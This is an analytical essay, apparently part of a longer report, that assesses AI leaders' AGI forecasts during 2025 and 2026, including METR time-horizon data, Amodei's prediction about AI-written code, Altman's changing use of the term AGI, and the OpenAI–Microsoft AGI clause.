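| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | No new estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | No new estimate |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, compared with a 36-fold rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and judged both increases to be on the long-run trend. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.2 months in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the pace hardly changed. Obsolete, using nearly the same figures, conceded "a relative slowdown", but the smaller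 rise also took less time.

The comparison with o3 is less favorable to GPT-5. OpenAI had released o3 in April, and GPT-5, released less than four months later, had a horizon about one and a half times as long. At that rate the horizon doubles in just under seven months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 but is much slower than the doubling every 109 days that METR measured on the same tasks for models since 2024. In the revised estimates, GPT-5's horizon is nearly 1.8 times o3's, which is still behind the recent trend. GPT-5's horizon was only about a fifth longer than that of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier.

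Both sides had a point, because GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on o3, but the gains since GPT-4 showed that progress was as fast as ever. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 and o3 overlap too much for the comparison to establish a slowdown. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

Epoch later built a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against the idea that refinement after pretraining was a poor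 substitute for scale. It was not available in August, though, because the analysis includes models up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November.

The complaint about unreliability held up best. METR had run a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. They believed the tools made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with the tools. METR also gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, and its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. This weakens the time-horizon figures too, since a model can do well on automatically graded tasks and still produce work that needs a lot of fixing.

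However, the trial measured only how useful tools from early 2025 were at the time. In the same progress report, METR said that AI was improving quickly.

### What the figures meant for AGI dates

Evidence that progress had not stalled did not show that the early dates were right. Extending METR's 2025 estimate for GPT-5 to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of about 14 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, the long-run rate, and about 60 hours if it doubles every 109 days. Fourteen hours is less than two working days, while 60 hours is a week and a half of skilled work, which begins to resemble the long tasks in Amodei's definition. Both extrapolations assume no stall, and Redwood Research later argued that meeting Anthropic's date would require progress far above the trend.

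METR's figures are also almost entirely for software tasks, at a 50% success rate. They don't directly measure ability in Nobel-level biology or whether a system can invent something as Hassabis requires, and they don't show how long a task a system would have to complete to count as AGI. The human times for the longest tasks are uncertain because, in the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

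The claim that progress had stalled was also compatible with AGI arriving fairly soon. Marcus told Newport that new techniques could make it attainable as early as the 2030s, which overlaps with Hassabis's window of 2030 to 2035. But Marcus rejected the idea that ever larger language models would lead to AGI, and so he rejected dates as near as 2027.

Few people in Washington made these distinctions. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and called AGI overhyped. The AI safety advocate Dave Kasten was struck by how many people there already considered GPT-5 a failure. Obsolete also found that the Financial Times had quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, selectively in an article about whether AI was hitting a wall. The article included his statement that people would naturally focus more on applications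 than on AGI, but left out his next sentence, which said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added that sentence after he complained publicly.

### Altman and the word AGI

At the briefing before GPT-5's launch, Altman had already said that the model was not AGI. He called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it was missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". One was the ability to keep learning from what it encounters once people are using it, which to him "feels like AGI".

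This is a substantial condition, usually called continual learning, and it appears in neither OpenAI's charter nor its looser description of AGI. In June he had suggested that people from 2020 would have called the ChatGPT of 2025 AGI. By August his own standard was higher, though he did not estimate how long continual learning would take.

Shortly after the launch, a CNBC interviewer asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'*. He explained that companies and people define it differently, and that one definition, AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", is a problem because work keeps changing. He thought the point was the "continuing exponential of model capability".

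Goldman treated this as a striking retreat from January, when Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told her that dropping the term helped OpenAI avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models. He said it was smarter for such companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors", and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

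Altman's remark was probably not a response to GPT-5, because he had made the same argument, including the point about the exponential, at the Snowflake conference in June. In November 2024 he had said that OpenAI preferred to talk about levels of progress, because asking whether a system is AGI or not "became too coarse as we get closer". In January 2025, however, he used the term AGI confidently.

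Despite that history, Tegmark could still be right, since a company can want to avoid regulation for years. But his explanation fits awkwardly with Altman's other statements. In the week of the launch, Altman was still advertising GPT-5 as a step towards AGI, and in June he had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company, which ought to worry a regulator more than AGI. Companies also had a financial reason to keep using the term. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that the people promoting AGI were those who "need to keep raising astonishing amounts of funding". If he was right, a company that dropped the term in public gave up a way to attract funding, unless it kept using the term with investors, as Tegmark suspected.

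Altman's reason is the simpler one, and the variety of definitions supports it. In the same week the investor Aaron Rosenberg, a former head of strategy at DeepMind, said AGI was within reach in five years if it meant performing better than 80% of people at 80% of economically relevant digital tasks, according to *'It's missing something'* (2025). That definition is clear and much easier to meet than Hassabis's. Altman could also have chosen one definition and given a date for it. Whatever his motive, dropping the term instead made it harder to hold him to any date for AGI.

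### Who changed a date

In April, Eric Schmidt had said that AGI would arrive within three to five years. On 19 August, he and Selina Xu published a New York Times essay titled "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." The essay called the timing of AGI uncertain, according to New Savanna (2025), a blog that quoted it.

Schmidt's April forecast was less his own view than it sounded. In the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he calls it the "San Francisco Consensus", saying that everyone who believed it lived there. At a Paris conference in July, a month before GPT-5, he said that many builders expected AI to transform the world in about three years and that his own estimate was about six, according to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*. His doubts about the consensus therefore came before the launch. It is not clear that they lasted, since in December he told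 a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn and improve by itself within four years, as The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reported. These forecasts are of different events, so it is hard to say whether his date for AGI moved. In August he mainly changed his advice, which was to spend less effort on AGI and more on useful products.

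Hassabis had no need to change his forecast, because GPT-5's critics complained of the same inconsistency that his definition of AGI rules out, and he had allowed years for fixing it. At Davos in January 2026, a moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he answered that he was "still on the same timeline", according to A Letter a Day. That puts his median at about 2030, the early end of the range he usually gave.

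Anthropic publicly repeated its date while talk of a stall was still widespread. A commenter on Redwood Research's analysis noticed that the forecast had disappeared from Anthropic's posts for a while. On 15 September, at a forum Anthropic held in Washington, Jack Clark said that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many major disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027, TIME reported. Amodei told the same audience that development would continue at a similar pace.

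Clark's timeline may be slightly looser than the one in Anthropic's March blog post. The post's "late 2026 or early 2027" ends in the spring or summer of 2027, while "the end of 2026 or 2027," TIME's paraphrase of Clark, can be read as allowing until December 2027. The difference may be the reporter's, but the dates in TIME match those in the full White House submission.

No head of a frontier lab is on record as moving an AGI date later because of GPT-5. Altman changed the word he used, but he had begun doing so well before the launch. He still expected AI to produce new mathematical theorems and scientific discoveries within about two years, and in October OpenAI gave dates for an automated researcher instead of for AGI. Safety forecasters had more to revise because they had published probabilities, and they revised them over the following months. Amodei had said in March that AI would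 be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and the six months ended in September.

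## The predictions that came due first

Few of the lab leaders' other forecasts came due before 2026, and even fewer involved anything a company could count. Amodei's prediction about code met both conditions, but people disagreed about what to count.

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said AI was advancing fastest in programming, and that the world was "not far" from one in which AI writes 90% of the code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said. He added, less certainly, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

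"May" is as weak as the "could" in Anthropic's letter to the White House, so the twelve-month claim could hardly fail at all.

Amodei also said that once AI wrote nearly all code, programmers would still decide what an app was for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. While those jobs remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. He expected AI to take over these "little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

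Within days, press coverage had dropped most of Amodei's qualifications. Fortune (2025) said that AI would be writing "90% of all the code produced", and captioned his photograph with a forecast that AI would write all code by the same time next year. Entrepreneur reported that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", although it quoted his "may" further down.

### Which code?

If Amodei meant all the code that anyone writes, as Fortune assumed, he was wrong by a wide margin. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that Google put AI's share of its code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. So even a company that builds its own frontier models was about 40 points short when the six months ended. The share written by people halved in the roughly half a year between the last two figures. If that continues,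 Google will pass 90% around the end of 2026, more than a year late.

Other companies were further behind. In Thubron's list from May 2026, Airbnb claimed 60%, Robinhood about 50% and the streaming service Fubo about 35%, while Microsoft's chief executive had put the share in some of its projects at 20% to 30%. The figures are hard to compare because some companies count new code, some count shipped code and some count any work that AI assisted. The financial company Chime said AI-assisted development had risen from 29% to 84% of its shipped code in four months, which looks more like a change in what its staff used than in what AI could do. All these companies were boasting, so the average across the world's programmers was probably lower.

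In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Greenblatt took the prediction to be about Anthropic's own code, which he called the charitable interpretation. That interpretation has some support in the transcript, where Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding".

Greenblatt counted merged code, meaning code added to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. It had to be the sort of code that employees write or might have written, which excludes synthetic data and anything models produce during their own training. The count includes code that nobody would have bothered to write before AI, such as a web page for viewing the results of one experiment.

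By that count, he estimated AI's share at about 50%, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If he included every script that somebody ran once and threw away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50%. But that share is hard to measure, and few people count such scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. So the prediction was true of some teams, possibly true of all useful code, and false of merged code.

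Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders cannot check. His 50% does fit the figures that Anthropic published later.

### Amodei's defence

Amodei first defended his prediction in September 2025, as the six months ended. He said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though only the top of that range matched the 90% he had predicted. He also said that people thought he had been wrong because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers.

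In October, Amodei spoke with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference. He said that some people thought the prediction had failed, but that within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true now". Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, though not uniformly. Mint's headline, *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*, left out that qualification.

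Greenblatt did not blame the journalists. He thought the first answer was false, and that the second came close to the truth without clearly withdrawing the first. He concluded that people should not put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff figures, especially when he has a reason to make AI progress sound fast. But he also found that people often misquote Amodei, and advised reading his exact words. If Anthropic thought the number was important, he wrote, it should publish the number and its method of measurement in something like a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. His larger worry was that the company would be just as slow to admit it if its early-2027 prediction failed.

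He also scored the forecast. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six months. Greenblatt now expected it to take nine to 15 months. He guessed that if he had published his own probabilities in March, he would have beaten Amodei by a modest margin of a little over one bit, meaning he would have given slightly more than twice the probability to what actually happened.

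In early 2026 Amodei stood by his 90% prediction, saying in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that it had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic. He recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been about 11. By his dating, the prediction would not have come due until around the end of 2025.

He also called it "a very weak criterion", and set out a series of harder ones:

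- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
- AI does all the tasks that engineers do today.
- Companies need 90% fewer engineers.

Amodei said people had mistaken his prediction of the first of these for a prediction of the last. Some had, and Fortune's report opened with the thousands of jobs that might be lost if he was right. But this doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection, which was only to the first.

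### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic published an official figure in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent.

The next figure came from the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares, which the company filed publicly on 26 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. A prospectus is a more careful source than remarks at a conference, since American law makes companies liable for false statements in it. It still leaves out half of what Greenblatt had asked for. Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a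 line, an edit or a whole set of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. The company also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes, and it warned that no outside party had verified several of its internal metrics. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, the figure also serves as advertising.

| Date | Who gave the figure | What it covers | AI's share |
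|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged code | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Code written at Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Amodei | Code on "many teams" | 90% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged code | About 50% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's finance chief | Anthropic's code | "90%-plus" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code | Over 80% |
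| September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | Contributions to the codebase | Over 90% |

The two figures for May 2026 look inconsistent, and the amount of code merged suggests that the lower one may be too low. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, their handwritten code would be an eighth of the total, and Claude's share would be 87.5%. If they wrote less by hand, Claude's share would be higher.

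If Claude's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, it did so 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had allowed three to six months, so it happened eight to 12 months after his window ended. Greenblatt's nine to 15 months was much closer, though it may have been slightly optimistic too.

The twelve-month forecast came due in March 2026. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Engineers at OpenAI made the same claim. But in May, Anthropic claimed only "more than 80%" for the company as a whole. Amodei had said "may", so he was not wrong, but his company had not reached "essentially all" on time.

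### Why the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity

Amodei told Benioff that when Claude writes 90% of the code, engineers can concentrate on the hardest 10%, or on supervising AI models, and end up "10 times more productive". A tenfold gain is possible only if writing code is the whole job. If it takes up half of an engineer's day and AI does 90% of it instantly, the day's work takes 55% as long as before, which makes the engineer about 1.8 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce that further. Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would bring less than a twofold gain, and that much of the extra code would be of very low value.

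One reader of his post objected that good engineering teams review code before merging it, so if they keep their standards, 90% should make engineers at least four times as productive. But sound code can be hardly worth writing. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, they reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, including minor fixes that nobody had found time for. The figures appear in a Japanese summary, HPかわさき's *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*.

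The engineers in that survey used Claude in about 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. Anthropic published lower estimates in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Its employees put the speed-up at 20% to 40%, as Redwood Research noted, at a time when AI was probably writing more than half of the company's merged code. Both sets of numbers are people's impressions of their own speed, which METR's trial had shown to be unreliable.

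Patel gave the example of compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into code a machine can run. Compilers already write all of that code, he said, and nobody measures productivity by it. Amodei agreed that the share of lines written and the gain in productivity were different things.

Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that its eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the true gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A few months later it told investors that code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures may measure different things, since a few employees running many agents can greatly raise an average without changing what the typical engineer does.

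Code output per engineer also leaves out the cost of the AI. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that since April 2026, the Claude usage of Anthropic's staff, valued at customer prices, has been worth more than the company's monthly payroll, excluding stock pay. The value of that usage rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

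Studies of other companies and projects found similar results. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, by He, Miller and colleagues, compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The projects using Cursor produced much more code at first. That increase faded, but the added complexity of their code and the extra warnings from automated checks persisted. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

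Amodei was right about hiring, at least at his own company. He had said that Anthropic would need just as many engineers, perhaps more, and its total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. By then Anthropic had started to report the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", a measure closer to what forecasters want to know. That share was 26% in August, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

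### Altman's agents and Musk's 2025

Altman forecast that in 2025 AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. Agents did start working in programming. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May, and its engineers reported in August that Claude could take more than 20 actions in a row before somebody had to step in, compared with about ten six months earlier. There is much less evidence that agents changed what companies produce. Anthropic's staff claimed gains of 20% to 50%, but they work for a company that makes an agent, and human reviewers almost always sent back the code that METR's agent wrote that summer. Altman was right about agents starting work, and 2025 was probably too early for them to change most companies' output, though because he said "may" he could not really have been wrong about either.

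Musk's forecast for 2025 failed. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models available at the end of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of four to five hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Professional programmers routinely finish longer tasks.

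Musk replaced the forecast with similar ones. In October 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5, xAI's next big model, would be AGI at 10% and rising. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and, without a "probably", that it would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. His dates for both milestones had moved back by one or two years in just under two years, so he was still predicting that AI smarter than any human was about as far away as when he started.

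## October to December 2025: new milestones and changed definitions

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and announced new terms with Microsoft. In a livestream the same day, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave dates for two of the company's internal research goals (transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025).

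Pachocki said OpenAI aimed to have AI "research interns" by September 2026 that could use a lot of computing power to noticeably speed up its researchers. By March 2028, it aimed to have a "fully automated AI researcher" that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Altman pointed out that March 2028 is about five years after the launch of GPT-4.

Pachocki, like METR, measured progress by time horizon. He put the current models at about five hours because they had matched the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 138 minutes. Contest problems are self-contained and easy to mark, so a model can match people on them well before it can do five hours of ordinary research. Pachocki expected the horizon to keep growing quickly, partly because models could use far more computation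 on each problem. He said it would be fine to devote entire data centres to a scientific breakthrough.

If the horizon starts at five hours and doubles every 109 days, the recent rate in METR's data, it would reach about 43 hours by the end of September 2026 and about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work, by the end of March 2028. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach about 16 hours, or two working days, by the first date and about 114 hours, or just under three working weeks, by the second. Starting from METR's lower figure would reduce all four estimates by more than half.

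So the existing trend was nearly enough to meet the intern goal, since an intern can be useful with tasks that last a few days. The researcher goal depends much more on which rate holds, because three weeks is enough for a modest experiment, while eight months is enough for a substantial research project.

### Forecasts or plans?

Both men presented the dates as uncertain. Pachocki said OpenAI "absolutely may be quite wrong" about them, but "this is currently how we plan and organize". Altman said the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

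The goals were primarily plans, although The Information, a technology news site, called them a "very specific prediction". A company has to hire people and buy chips long before it needs them, so it may sensibly plan around a date it thinks it has only a 30% chance of meeting. Missing such a date would be weak evidence of poor judgement.

But Altman attached a loose forecast to the plan, and his confidence varied during the livestream. When he first repeated the dates, he called them "plausible". Later he said that OpenAI would need far more data centres if the research succeeded, "which we think it will". That implies a chance above 50%. Answering a question, he went back to a softer claim, that the September 2026 goal gave the company "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward. A chance of 30% to 60% for the intern goal fits most of these statements.

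OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. Altman's wording was firmest when he was explaining why the company might want more. But he and Pachocki did not claim to have secret evidence. Asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public models, Pachocki said the company had not been "withholding something extremely crazy". Altman said it had many of the pieces and expected them to be impressive in combination.

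Altman had become more cautious about scientific discovery. In June he had written that systems able to find novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026. In October he thought it "plausible" that 2026 models would begin to make "small discoveries", with medium or perhaps larger ones by 2028.

### The automated researcher and the charter's AGI

Asked by a viewer when AGI would happen, Pachocki replied that people would look back on these years as the period when it did. He said OpenAI's researchers had once imagined AGI as a single point in time but had found it more continuous. Chess, Go, natural language and mathematics all once looked like milestones on the way to AGI. He now treats them as rough signs of how many years remain, and he noted that the milestones have been arriving closer together.

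Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". He thought it "much more useful" to aim for a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work. The automated researcher would also have to be autonomous, but it would need to do only one job, and Pachocki did not say that it had to do that job better than people. A system could therefore run AI research projects and be unable to do most other work. Because the charter's definition requires only most paid work, a system could also meet it without being able to do research. The two milestones may still be reached close together, since an automated researcher could help build its own successors.

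Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do *any* economically valuable task at human level or better. He still uses that definition, and complains that people now leave out physical work, calling the omission "a pretty major concession". He guessed that work a person could do from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. If he is right, no system confined to a computer could meet even the charter's looser definition, because 10% to 20% is far less than "most" of the work people are paid to do.

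By the day of the livestream, press coverage already reflected the concession. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI had defined AGI as a system able to do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That definition is easier to meet than the charter's, which does not contain the word "cognitive" and requires systems to outperform humans.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

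On the day Altman called the term AGI overloaded, OpenAI published a contract with Microsoft that still depended on it. The companies' arrangement had depended on the term since Microsoft first invested in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, traced the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

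The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, and the companies seem to have agreed on a financial one. In December 2024 The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between them. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

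This test depended on whether OpenAI's systems were capable of earning the early investors their full return, which has little to do with intelligence. A popular chatbot could pass with enough subscribers, and a system that matched every scientist would fail if OpenAI could not sell it. The threshold protected Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems met it.

Even so, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The two reports are compatible if the decision was OpenAI's but the profit test limited when OpenAI could make it.

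OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The companies also made AGI matter less:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
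- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud would remain the only place to buy access to OpenAI's models through an API, until AGI.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its stake in the new company was about 27%, worth about $135 billion.

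Verification would have ended the revenue share, so OpenAI would still have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. That conflict explains why they wanted an outside judge, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or which definition the panel would use.

The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge concluded the same.

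### Karpathy's decade and Sutskever's range

Karpathy had given Patel his date about ten days before OpenAI's livestream. People in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents, but he thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He said people should think of an agent as an employee or an intern. He used agents such as Claude Code every day and found them impressive, but he would not yet hire one, because they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well enough and did not remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade.

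OpenAI was about to set itself the goal of building an intern within eleven months, but not the kind Karpathy meant. His intern is a colleague who learns on the job, while OpenAI's had to speed up its researchers using a great deal of computing power, so a company could build OpenAI's version without coming close to his.

Patel asked Karpathy why it should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy based the number on judgement, not a model. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years and seen how they turned out, and he thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. That is a weak basis for a date, though Amodei also relied on judgement for the last and most important step of his argument.

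Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which turned his best guess into the earliest possible date. Press reports had tended to do the opposite, making AGI sound nearer than the speaker had said.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave a much wider range. He now heads Safe Superintelligence, a research company that has raised $3 billion and has no product to sell. On 25 November Patel asked him when a system would be able to learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. "I think like 5 to 20," Sutskever said, referring to years, which puts the date between 2030 and 2045.

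He gave no probabilities for his range of 5 to 20 years. If he thought of it in ratios, as people often do with a range that wide, its middle is the square root of 5 × 20, or ten years, which would put his central guess at about 2035, the same as Karpathy's. The simple average of 5 and 20 would put it two or three years later.

Sutskever expected the methods that other labs were using to "go some distance and then peter out". He thought these methods lacked reliable generalization, the ability to apply what a system has learned to new situations as dependably as people do. He said nobody knew how to build that yet. His early date of 2030 therefore depends on a discovery, while Amodei's date depends on existing trends continuing.

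He also objected to the word AGI, which he thought had caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", the old programs that could beat a champion at chess and do nothing else. In that sense of the word, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people know very little of what there is to know and learn what they need as they go. The system he would release would be like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to train as a programmer or a doctor. Such a system could arrive some time before one that already outperforms people at most work, so in that respect his dates are for an easier target than the charter's.

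### "AGI kinda went whooshing by"

Altman made his most quoted remark about AGI that winter in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology newsletter and podcast. They spoke at OpenAI's headquarters on 16 December, and the interview came out two days later. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, Kantrowitz (2025) wrote that OpenAI was in a "Code Red" over Google's new Gemini 3 model and that worries about the cost of AI data centres were growing.

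Altman said the industry had made a mistake by never defining AGI, and that attention had moved on to superintelligence, another term without an agreed meaning. He proposed that everyone accept that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, at least so far. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, according to the transcription in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He called the present a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and more are starting to think so.

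He was proposing, half jokingly, a way to end an argument about a word. The proposal had no effect on the Microsoft contract, which required a formal declaration and the panel's agreement. He had already predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years and whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society. In December he offered to count that prediction as fulfilled.

That is hard to reconcile with what he said in August, that GPT-5 was not AGI partly because it could not keep learning once people were using it. OpenAI had not solved continual learning by December. A profile published with the livestream transcript quotes Pachocki, in March 2026, still describing it as "the thing that we're building". So Altman had lowered his standard while the models still fell short of the old one.

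He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. This definition is clear and very demanding, but it is hard to test because no country is likely to make an AI system its president.

Windows Central wrongly inferred that Hassabis "seemingly shared the same sentiments" from his remark that the world was on the verge of AGI. Hassabis thought AGI was close but had not arrived, and he still gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His co-founder Legg also ended the year with the same estimate he had started with, a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. That date fits the forecast he published in 2011.

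### What each leader did with his date

In the table, "date kept" means that the leader still stood by his forecast at the end of 2025, not that the forecast came true. Karpathy is missing because he did not run one of the labs trying to build AGI.

| Leader | Earlier position | Position around the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | The same, or the end of 2027 on a loose reading of Clark's words in September | Date kept |
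| Hassabis | 50% chance of AGI by about 2030 | The same | Date kept |
| Legg | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | The same | Date kept |
| Musk | AI smarter than any person, probably in 2025 | The end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Date moved |
| Zuckerberg | "Full general intelligence", no date | Superintelligence, no date | Term dropped |
| Altman | AGI, probably before January 2029 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Milestone replaced |
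| Sutskever | Superintelligence, built directly | A system that learns as well as a person, in 5 to 20 years | Milestone replaced |

Altman is the hardest to classify. In August he called AGI "not a super useful term", which would group him with Zuckerberg. He stopped using the term in forecasts but kept using it in most other contexts. On the livestream he talked about building "a personal AGI" for everyone and described OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

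His dates do not look like a disguised delay, because March 2028 comes ten months before the end of the presidential term in which he had expected AGI. He could reach both milestones on his original schedule. If he had set the research goal to hide that AGI was delayed, he would have had little reason to choose a date so early and so easy to remember.

Musk is the only leader who openly moved his date, and he did so because it had run out. Three of the leaders who kept theirs had dates at least a year away. They could not yet have missed those dates, so keeping them is little evidence of how good the forecasts were.

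### Redefinition, or a better target?

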